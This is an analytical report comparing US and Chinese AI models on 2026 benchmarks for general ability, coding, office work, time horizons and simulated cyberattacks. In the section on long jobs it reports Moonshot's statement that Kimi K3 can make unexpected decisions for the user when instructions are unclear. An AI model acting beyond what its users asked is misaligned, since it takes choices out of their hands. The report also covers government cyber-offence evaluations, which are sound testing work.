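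By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, by 18 points, up from 13. Tom's Hardware reported that Artificial Analysis had changed its method "over recent weeks", adding benchmarks on which Chinese models did slightly worse, including Omniscience, which measures how often a model is likely to make things up. The November scores may therefore not be directly comparable with September's. If they are, the leading US score rose by 7 points in about two months while K3.1 Pro gained 3 on K3, so most of the increase in the gap came from new US models.

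| Date | Best US model listed | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 60 | 3 points |
| Late September 2026, version 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | GLM-5.3: 45; Kimi K3: 44 | 13 to 14 points |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 points |

Because the method changed, scores can be compared reliably within a row but not down a column. Those within-row comparisons leave little doubt that the leading US model was much further ahead on the tests used in November than on those used in August.

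### Nearly level on LiveBench and Arena

Bloomberg Intelligence found the opposite trend on LiveBench. The gap it measured fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in October, after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the figures, argued that China's progress "casts doubt on the long-term stability of US technological supremacy".

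V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, 2.3 points behind Anthropic's best model. If Anthropic's model was first, the top six models were within 2.3 points, and the benchmark hardly separates them. Only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese. Mint doesn't name the models behind the 15% and 9% figures, so it isn't clear how much of the narrowing came from Chinese gains and how much from a slowdown in US scores.

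Artificial Analysis shows a much larger gap than Bloomberg Intelligence, even when both gaps are calculated the same way. In late September, GLM-5.3 was 22% below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. A few weeks later, Bloomberg Intelligence published a gap of 3% for V4.1 Flash. The two figures cover different Chinese models, but V4.1 Flash would have to be far better than GLM-5.3 for that to be the main reason for the difference.

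Arena, which ranks models by popular vote, also puts the two countries close together. Stanford's AI Index cited it in April when reporting that the performance gap "has effectively closed" and that US and Chinese models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In Epoch's data, by contrast, no Chinese model held the record at any time from 2023 to the end of 2025.

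Both findings can be right, because Arena and Epoch measure different things. Epoch's index combines benchmarks that mostly check whether an answer or program is correct. Arena's voters may prefer an answer for its style or layout, and when both models handle an everyday request well, voters may have no reason to favour the more capable one.

Arena's rankings also vary with the type of request. Kimi K3 led in front-end coding in July but ranked ninth on a combined text leaderboard, apparently Arena's, where its predecessor had ranked 38th, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. On that leaderboard, K3 ranked first in three professional categories, including medicine and healthcare.

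### Why the same models can look close or far apart

The choice of tests matters most when a model is much better at some things than others. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. An index that counted wins on Moonshot's list would put K3 ahead of Sol, but Artificial Analysis put it behind.

Interconnects argues that GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than Claude Fable or GPT Sol. It says many labs buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. If so, a Chinese model can rise quickly on an index of well-known tests, then fall back when the evaluator adds new ones. GLM-5.3's results on Artificial Analysis fit this explanation but don't prove it, because new US models arrived in the same weeks.

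The gap also depends on whether it is measured in points or in time. A new US record immediately widens the gap in points, but it doesn't change the backward-looking lag. Suppose the best Chinese model scores 50 and a US model reached 50 six months ago. If the US record rises from 60 to 70 tomorrow, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20, but the lag is still six months. Fable 5.2 may have had this effect in November, when the Artificial Analysis gap grew. The lag will grow only if Chinese labs take longer to pass levels US labs have already reached.

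Timing also adds noise to these comparisons. Bloomberg Intelligence made its comparison soon after a strong DeepSeek release, and Tom's Hardware soon after a strong Anthropic one. Epoch's daily averages avoid this problem, but none goes past May.

### Is the gap narrowing or widening?

In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read a widening gap in CAISI's chart and contrasted it with Artificial Analysis, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. It added that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. But CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and Epoch, which is independent of the government, found a lag only about two months shorter for the same spring. CAISI wrote that the US "tends to lead" China by roughly eight months, and didn't claim that the lag in months was growing.

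The estimates in months show no clear trend over the year. They put the lag at about eight months for V4 Pro in April, six for GLM-5.2 in June, four to six for K3 in July, and six to seven for GLM-5.3. The lag may have shortened in the summer and then lengthened again, but differences in method could also explain the changes. All the estimates except K3's are close to the seven-month average Epoch measured from 2023 to 2025.

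The broad measurements differ on how close K3 came to the US leaders in July. It was almost level with them on Artificial Analysis and in some of Arena's rankings, but still months behind on scaling01's version of Epoch's index and well behind on the cyber tests. K3 probably closed some of the distance, but the claim that it erased the US lead depends on the more favourable indexes.

Qian, writing around December, argues that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind, while commentators kept describing them as catching up. That is true of the estimates in months, but the gap did narrow on LiveBench and UK AISI's cyber tests, each by its own measure. It also narrowed between CAISI's two estimates, if we ignore the change of tests. On Artificial Analysis, the gap has widened since August, partly because of its new methods. Epoch's results point to a steady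 lag. Its generous test gave an average of three months for open-weight models from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. According to CIW, Arena's gap has moved between near parity and a few per cent since early 2025, which is too little to show a trend.

The table gives the lag only where an evaluator published one or where release dates allow a reasonable estimate.

| Index and evaluator | Date | Models compared | Score gap | Lag |
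|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best US and Chinese models each day | Varied | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| ECI, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models each day | 8 points on average | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| ECI, estimated by scaling01 | July 2026 | US models and Kimi K3 | 5.5 points behind Mythos Preview | 4 to 6 months |
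| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 | Not reported | 6 to 7 months |
| IRT score, CAISI | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 460 points | About 8 months |
| IRT score, CAISI | July 2026 | GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2 | Similar scores | About 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis | August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 | 3 points | About 2 months, counted from Fable 5 |
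| Artificial Analysis, version 4.3 | Late September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 | 13 points | No estimate |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 points | No estimate |
| LiveBench, Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Anthropic's best model and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.3 points (3%) | No estimate |
| Arena text ranking | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview | 39 points | No estimate |

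## How close are the two countries' models at writing software?

The evidence that Chinese models match US ones is stronger for coding than for general ability. scaling01, who put Kimi K3 four to six months behind overall, still rated its coding as comparable to that of the best US models. Interconnects placed GLM-5.3 roughly at the frontier on agentic coding benchmarks. In results from October and November 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all reported scores slightly above Claude Opus 5.5's on tasks that involve changing existing code. But on ProgramBench, which requires writing a whole program, Opus 5.5 scored 65.0 and the best Chinese model tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 31.5. Almost all of these recent scores come from the Chinese developers themselves.

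### A bug fix from start to finish

The best-known test of repairing existing code is SWE-bench Verified. CAISI uses 489 of its problems, drawn from 12 popular software projects such as the web framework Django. For each problem, the model receives a copy of the project's code and an issue, which is a user's bug report or request for a change. It then works as an agent, searching and editing files and running programs, until it submits its changes or uses up its budget.

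The following bug is invented, but real problems involve the same steps. A website shows search results ten to a page, and a user reports that a search with exactly 20 results produces an empty third page. The model searches the code for the function that counts pages and finds that it divides the number of results by ten, drops the remainder and adds one. For 25 results that gives 2 + 1 = 3 pages, which is right. For 20 results it also gives 2 + 1 = 3, one too many.

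The model writes a short script to confirm the bug, then changes the function to divide by ten and round up. Now 25 results give three pages and 20 give two. But when the model runs the project's existing tests, one fails. The old code returned one page even when a search found nothing, and the site used that page to display a "no results" message. The new code returns zero pages, so the message has disappeared. The model makes the function always return at least one page, runs the tests again and submits its work.

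The benchmark then runs its own tests on the changed code. Some check that the reported bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. A model that stopped after its first change would pass the test with 20 results and fail the test with none. CAISI reports the percentage of relevant tests that the changed code passes, which doesn't measure whether the code is readable or well designed.

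In this short job, a user has already found the bug, and an existing test catches the model's first mistake. A model that writes a whole program from scratch has to find its own mistakes, and an early one can affect everything it writes afterwards.

### Changes to existing code

CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with the same harness and token budget for every model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, and GLM-5.2, which came out 19 days later, scored 75.3%, failing almost twice as many tasks. The gap was smaller between GPT-5.5 (81.0%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (73.6%), which came out a day apart. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. In CAISI's results, it scored slightly below Opus 4.6, which was released in February and scored 79%, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

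DeepSeek's own figures were closer, at 80.6% for V4 Pro, 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Mint's *DeepSeek is back*. CAISI, an outside evaluator that tested both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 in the same way, scored V4 Pro 7 points lower than DeepSeek did but Opus 4.6 only about 2 points lower, leaving a gap of about 5 points between them. DeepSeek may have chosen a harness that suited its model, or CAISI's budget may have cut V4 Pro off too early.

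SWE-bench Pro requires larger code changes than SWE-bench Verified. The data company Scale released it when most top models were already scoring over 70% on Verified. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 codebases, and a solution changes an average of 107 lines across four files, according to Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). The best scores at launch were 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1. Both models are too old to show the current gap, but the drop shows that models with similar scores on Verified could still differ considerably on harder repairs.

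Developers now often cite DeepSWE, which tests bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The table compares models by release date, although some tests took place later.

| Release period | US model | Chinese model | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5: 67.0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro preview: 12.8 | 54.2 points |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 70.0 | GLM-5.2: 46.2 | 23.8 points |
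| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.0 | Kimi K3: 67.3 | 5.7 points |
| September to October 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5: 74.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October update: 77.0 | −2.8 points |

The US scores up to July come from DeepSWE's official leaderboard. K3's score does too, according to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's launch report for the model. K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's own harness, so the harness made little difference. The GLM-5.2 score is Z.ai's own. The score for the V4 Pro preview comes from *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews. Other Chinese models may have done better than the V4 Pro preview in April.

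V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 54 points behind on DeepSWE. SWE-bench Verified, the older test, evidently didn't measure most of the difference between them. The version that DeepSeek released in August scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, almost five times the preview's score.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has joined the leading group. The company reported that it scored 75.7 "in coding evaluations", compared with 75.2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2 for Opus 5.5, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model, claims it beats GPT-6.1-Sol*. The test is probably DeepSWE 1.1, because Moonshot's results also give Opus 5.5 a score of 74.2 on it. Alibaba also claimed that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. That fits their DeepSWE scores of 67.4 and 75.5.

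If so, six models from five labs are within 3 points of each other, and the Chinese ones hold the top three places. DeepSeek's model is also cheap, at about $0.20 per coding task, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. But the best US score rose by only about 2 points between July and November, even though US labs released several stronger models, so DeepSWE may be near its ceiling, with few remaining tasks that any model can solve. Outside evidence on the first version of V4.1 Flash was also more modest than the launch figures. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reported that this evidence pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

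### Work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench tests models on tasks done in a terminal, a text window where programmers type commands to run programs, install software or repair a server. In version 4.0, the tasks run in real environments with limited computing resources, and each has its own strict tests, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

In July, the best models were almost level on version 2.1. Moonshot reported 88.3 for Kimi K3, 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 84.6 for Claude Fable 5. Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness and took the other models' best available scores, according to Kimi's launch report. A month later, OhmyNews published a comparison that listed Fable 5 at 88.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 87.9. Using that score for Fable 5 would shrink K3's lead over it from 3.7 points to 0.3.

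The models were much further apart on version 4.0. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November, IT之家 published results for six models in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 63.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 38.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 68.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 40.0 |
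| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October update | 42.3 | 15.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 8.1 |

K3.1 Pro was practically level with Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the other two Chinese models were 24 to 25 points behind. GLM-5.2 had been only 6 points behind the leader on version 2.1, which was probably saturated.

The 24-point gap could reflect a short lag. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, V4.1 Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Much of the gap therefore opened when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September.

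On the science version, K3.1 Pro scored 30 points below Astra but almost matched Fable 5.1. K3.1 Pro handles general terminal work as well as the best US models, but they can evidently do scientific terminal work that it cannot.

The US scores in the table are "with fallback". Kimi's launch report uses this term for Fable 5 to mean that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request Fable 5 refuses under its usage policy. These scores reflect what a customer gets, but they can understate what the strongest model could do without those restrictions.

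### Whole programs and long jobs

Moonshot's July report includes three benchmarks of larger jobs. On one of them, SWE Marathon, K3 scored 42, ahead of Opus 4.8 (40), GPT-5.6 Sol (39) and Fable 5 (35). K3 and the Claude models all used Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, so K3's lead over them doesn't come from a harness built for it. The earlier GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 14 and 13. Scores in both countries roughly tripled within three months, and K3 passed the best US score seven weeks after Opus 4.8 came out.

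K3.1 Pro had a wider lead on SWE Marathon 1.1, scoring 51.7 against 46.3 for Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 42.5, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 40.0, according to IT之家. Unlike on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the other Chinese models also kept up with the US models.

FrontierSWE's "dominance" score ranks each model against the others instead of counting solved tasks. Fable 5 led with 86.6 and K3 came second with 81.2, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 71.3. GLM-5.2 scored 67.3, slightly above Opus 4.8 at 66.7. Moonshot ran the tests on K3 and Sol, took the other models' scores from the benchmark's website, then recalculated all the scores with the official script.

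On the third benchmark, ProgramBench, the result changed completely between July and November.

| Period | Best US score | Best Chinese score | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.6 | Kimi K3: 77.8 | −0.2 points |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 65.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 31.5 | 33.5 points |

K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so it is very unlikely to be 46 points worse. The November figures almost certainly come from stricter scoring or harder tasks. An evaluation guide on Tabbit describes K3's 77.8 as a raw pass rate, which would count every test a model passes even if the whole program doesn't work.

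Suppose two models each write ten programs, and each program is put through 100 tests. The first model passes every test on seven programs and 27 tests on each of the other three. The second passes 78 tests on each of the ten. Both have a pass rate of about 78%, but only the first has finished any programs. If the November score counts finished programs, or nearly finished ones, K3 may already have been behind in July without the pass rate showing it.

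Fable 5.1 scored 53.5 on the November version and Astra 50.0, so all three US models were well ahead of K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 29.1 and GLM-5.3 19.0. Moonshot makes K3.1 Pro and had no reason to exaggerate the US lead when it published these scores.

It also published an unfavourable result from Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, its internal test of long coding jobs. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2, behind Astra's 66.5 but 2 to 3 points ahead of both Claude models. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, launched its Hy4 model in November and acknowledged in official documents that gaps remained in long coding jobs and research-level mathematics, according to OhmyNews.

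### GPU code and web pages

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. In KernelBench, a model is given a working calculation and has to write a kernel that produces the same result faster. A day after K3's launch, scaling01 reported that K3 shared the lead on this benchmark with Fable 5.

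Moonshot got a similar result in its own test, which gave each model up to 24 hours to speed up four kernel tasks on Nvidia's H200 and another company's chips. K3 performed about as well as Fable 5 and much better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, some of the kernels were for Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, which are parts of K3's own design. According to Kimi's launch report, an early version of K3 did most of the Moonshot team's kernel work, so K3 may have trained on similar code. KernelBench is better evidence of parity because Moonshot didn't choose the tasks.

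The same report describes two longer projects. In one, K3 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a GPU. Moonshot says the compiled code ran at least as fast as code compiled with Triton, an established tool. In the other, K3 designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run, and the chip worked in simulation. These demonstrations show that K3 can sometimes finish a long job, but not how often it fails or whether a US model would have done better.

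For web pages, the main evidence is K3's first place in Arena's vote-based ranking in July. Voters can see whether a page looks good and whether its buttons work, but they don't have to maintain the code. The result is therefore evidence of parity in front-end design, but it provides little evidence about large software projects.

Arena also has a ranking for longer tasks, Agent Arena, which is based on signs of success or failure in real users' sessions, such as confirmation that a task is done, complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro came 13th overall but was the best open-weight model both overall and in the coding category, according to IT之家. Its overall place is much lower than K3's first place for web pages, but the overall ranking also covers office work and chat.

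### Does the gap grow with the length of the job?

US models do not always have a large lead on longer jobs. In the November results that IT之家 printed for SWE Marathon, Moonshot's long-horizon test and ProgramBench, the US lead was large only on ProgramBench.

| Benchmark | Type of job | Best US score | Best Chinese score | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Changes to existing code | Opus 5.5: 74.2 | V4.1 Flash: 77.0 | −2.8 |
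| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal work | Opus 5.5: 66.4 | K3.1 Pro: 65.7 | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific terminal work | Astra: 68.1 | K3.1 Pro: 38.1 | 30.0 |
| PostTrain Bench 1.2 | Post-training an AI model | Fable 5.1: 44.6 | K3.1 Pro: 36.5 | 8.1 |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 | Long engineering jobs | Astra: 66.5 | K3.1 Pro: 61.2 | 5.3 |
| SWE Marathon 1.1 | Long software jobs | Opus 5.5: 46.3 | K3.1 Pro: 51.7 | −5.4 |
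| ProgramBench | Whole programs | Opus 5.5: 65.0 | K3.1 Pro: 31.5 | 33.5 |

The results from early summer are just as mixed. Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 27 on SWE Marathon, which has longer tasks. But GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead on FrontierSWE, which also tests large jobs, so the gap doesn't seem to grow consistently with task length.

Small differences in reliability should add up over a long job, as in the earlier example of 20 steps that all have to succeed. But a coding agent can often notice a failed test and fix its mistake, so one failure need not ruin the job. Training also affects how well a model handles long jobs. Moonshot says it particularly emphasized long, difficult tasks when training K3, and that this can lead K3 to make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear. Automatic tests of the finished code may not catch this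 fault.

The Chinese labs' models seem to differ more on longer tasks. On Moonshot's general coding test, Kimi Code Bench 2.0, K3.1 Pro led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 1 point (77.1 to 76.1). On the long-horizon version, it led by almost 10 points. Moonshot wrote both tests, so they may favour its model, but the bias would have to be much stronger in the long-horizon test to explain the wider gap.

DeepSeek may narrow that difference with V4.1 Pro, which it had not released by 8 November. A developer ran what he took to be a trial version on his private set of 50 tasks. It solved 32, compared with 24 for the August version of V4 Pro, according to 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a user-uploaded report on a Chinese news portal. The two versions were similarly likely to succeed at least once, but the newer one more often succeeded three times in a row, and that consistency matters in long jobs. However,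 he may have tested V4.1 Flash, because DeepSeek was still redirecting V4 Pro requests to that model.

The evidence that Chinese models match US ones is strongest for bounded changes to existing code, GPU kernels and web pages. Moonshot's best model also keeps up on general terminal work and some long jobs. US models are clearly ahead at writing complete programs and at scientific work in a terminal. Job length alone is a poor guide to the gap, since SWE Marathon shows that a Chinese model can lead even on long jobs. ProgramBench suggests that whether the model has to get an entire program right matters more.

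The November comparison also leaves out some of the strongest US models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which set the ECI record that month, and every version of Gemini 4. The most recent Gemini model in these coding comparisons is 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's own figures from April put it level with DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified and less than a point ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Including Fable 5.2 could widen the US lead on ProgramBench or remove K3.1 Pro's lead on SWE Marathon.

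## How do they compare on long tasks carried out with tools?

Outside coding, Chinese models have come closest to US ones in office work and web research. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came third on one test of office work and second on another. The only models ahead of it were US ones released less than six weeks earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got little more than half as far as the strongest US models. It took more turns and more time than its rivals. By October, a US model scored slightly higher than K3 at less than half the cost.

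### Why small differences grow over many steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of finishing the job (0.99^100). At 98% per step, the chance is only 13%. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first is almost three times as likely to finish the job.

| Steps in the job | 99% reliable per step | 98% reliable per step |
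|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% |

Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of job it can handle. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job, compared with a 34-step job for a model at 98%.

This calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired. But agents often repair their errors. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and fixes none, while another makes a mistake in 2% of steps but fixes three quarters of them. The second leaves a mistake in 0.5% of steps, so it finishes the 100-step job 61% of the time, compared with 37% for the first. Steps also differ in difficulty. If 99 of them are trivial and one is very hard, the result depends almost entirely on the hard one, and the length of the job barely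 matters.

Made-up facts are among the harder errors to repair, because later steps can build on them without any visible failure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 51% for K3, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6. This is the share of questions a model doesn't get right on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. K3 also got more questions right (46%, up from 33%), so its wrong answers rose only from about 26% to 28% of all questions.

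### Office work

In the GDPval-AA test, models prepare work such as presentations and analyses, using tools to run code and browse the web. Every model runs in the same open-source harness, Stirrup, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). Artificial Analysis compares the models' work head to head and calculates Elo ratings from the results. The table shows its July ratings for version 2 of the test; the rating for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The last column converts the difference in ratings into the share of comparisons K3 should win, ignoring ties.

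| Model | Rating | K3's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,760 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,743 | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 1,668 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,600 | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,514 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,494 | 73% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,190 | 94% |

K3 beat Opus 4.8, which came out 49 days earlier, and lost to Fable 5, which came out 37 days earlier. Its lag on this test was therefore a little over five weeks, counting only generally available models. The ratings don't include Claude Mythos Preview. If that model is also better than K3 at this work, the lag would be more than three months.

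These ratings can't be compared with those from other versions. K2.6 was rated 1,520 on the first version in April, 330 points higher than on version 2. Artificial Analysis re-anchored the scale again in September.

K3 did even better on AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models search through thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and app mock-ups. In results that Artificial Analysis published on 21 July, K3 had a rating of 1,543, just behind Fable 5 (1,574) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501) and Opus 4.8 (1,347). It met 51% of the grading criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol. K3's presentations were weaker than its analysis and clearly worse than Sol's presentations.

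K3 evidently completes long tasks, but it worked slowly. It averaged 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. It also took more turns than its US rivals, with 83 compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol. A turn is one response from the model, usually followed by a tool's result.

K3 came first on AutomationBench-AA in July, completing 53% of the tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, the test has 657 private business workflows in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and a model must finish each task without breaking the business's rules. APEX-Agents, another test of professional work, contributed to scaling01's estimate of K3's overall ability, but scaling01 gave no separate APEX-Agents score.

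### How new tests changed the Artificial Analysis gap

Artificial Analysis includes several of these tests in its Intelligence Index, and changes in the selection account for much of the gap that opened in autumn 2026. In August, Claude Opus 5 led K3 by 3 points, 63 to 60. On version 4.3 of the index in early September, it led by 7, 51 to 44. Neither model had changed, so the wider gap came entirely from the revised index. Claude Opus 5.5 then scored 58, 14 points ahead of K3.

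Kimi K3.1 Pro closed most of that gap when it came out. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* that it scored 55 on 23 October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and 3 points behind Opus 5.5. A month later its score was 47, 18 points behind the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0 in between, which almost certainly explains K3.1 Pro's 8-point fall. The other 7 points come from the higher leading score. Fable 5.2's real advance may be larger than 7 points, because the new version may have lowered US models' scores too.

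The weights help explain why version 5.0 was less favourable to K3.1 Pro. Version 5.0 drops GDPval-AA and gives 15% of the total to Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work in a terminal (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). K3.1 Pro trailed Opus 5.5 by 25 points on that test, which adds almost 4 points to the gap between them on the index. K3.1 Pro was nearly level with US models on the everyday work that dominated the October version, but much weaker on the science that Artificial Analysis added in November.

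### Web research, tool calls and computer use

BrowseComp tests whether models can find information that is hard to locate on the web. In November 2025, Moonshot reported 60.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 54.9% for GPT-5 and 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Mint's *What is Kimi AI?*. In February 2026, Z.ai reported 75.9% for GLM-5 and 67.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of three US models. Chinese models led both times, but their developers ran the comparisons, and the results are too old to show whether the lead has lasted. BrowseComp may also suit reinforcement learning particularly well, because its answers are short and easy for a program to check.

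In the tau-bench tests, a model provides customer service to a simulated customer. It uses tools to look things up and make changes, and has to follow the company's rules. In the same February results, GLM-5 scored 89.7% on version 2, slightly below Opus 4.5 at 91.6%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, at 85.3% and 85.5%.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 were much further apart on Vending-Bench 2, a far longer task in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. GPT-5.2 ended with $3,591 and V3.2 with $1,034. GLM-5 beat both with $4,432, but Opus 4.5 ($4,967) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ($5,478) made more. Similar scores on customer-service conversations are evidently a poor guide to how well two models will manage a business over many decisions. GLM-5's result also shows that a Chinese model could already compete with US ones on such a task in early 2026.

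For computer use, where a model operates programs through the screen as a person would, there seems to be no matched comparison of the newest US and Chinese models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations of how quickly the models respond. Without a Chinese score on the same version, these results show only how fast US models are improving.

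### Time horizons

METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on tasks of many lengths, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

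Time horizons in software have been doubling about every four months, according to scaling01. If every step of a task is equally likely to fail, doubling the horizon means halving the error rate per step. A model that makes twice as many unrepaired errors per step as the leader would then be about four months behind. This estimate is rough because real tasks mix easy and hard steps.

METR has measured few Chinese models. It published *DeepSeek and Qwen Evaluation Results* in June 2025 and has also tested Kimi K2 Thinking on its original set of tasks. Its current set, Time Horizon 1.1, had no results for Chinese models when an analysis appeared in *louismegatron's shortform*, no later than April 2026. METR seems not to have published a time horizon for any Chinese model released in 2026, so its chart can't show how far V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 trail US models.

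louismegatron used the older data to argue that Chinese models can match US ones by trying each task twice, and still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p, it succeeds at least once in two independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)². That equals 50% when p is 29%. So on tasks where the US model succeeds half the time, the Chinese model needs to succeed on 29% of single attempts.

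In most of the pairs compared in one forum post, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and OpenAI's o3, two attempts were enough for the Chinese model to match the US model's success rate on one attempt. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which needed more than two to match Claude Opus 4.5. This means K2 Thinking succeeded on less than 29% of single attempts at tasks of the length at which Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time.

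This argument has two problems. Someone has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy when a program can check the result but hard for something like a market analysis. The attempts also aren't really independent. A 29% success rate could mean that a model has a 29% chance on every task, in which case a second attempt helps a lot, or that it always solves the same 29% of tasks, in which case a second attempt doesn't help at all.

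### Attacks on simulated networks

The best independent results on long tasks come from the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, but they cover only cybersecurity. In "The Last Ones", a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known software flaws into a working attack. The table gives results the two testers published in July and August 2026. The US average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak scores.

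| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: runs completed, out of 10 | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench: score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% |
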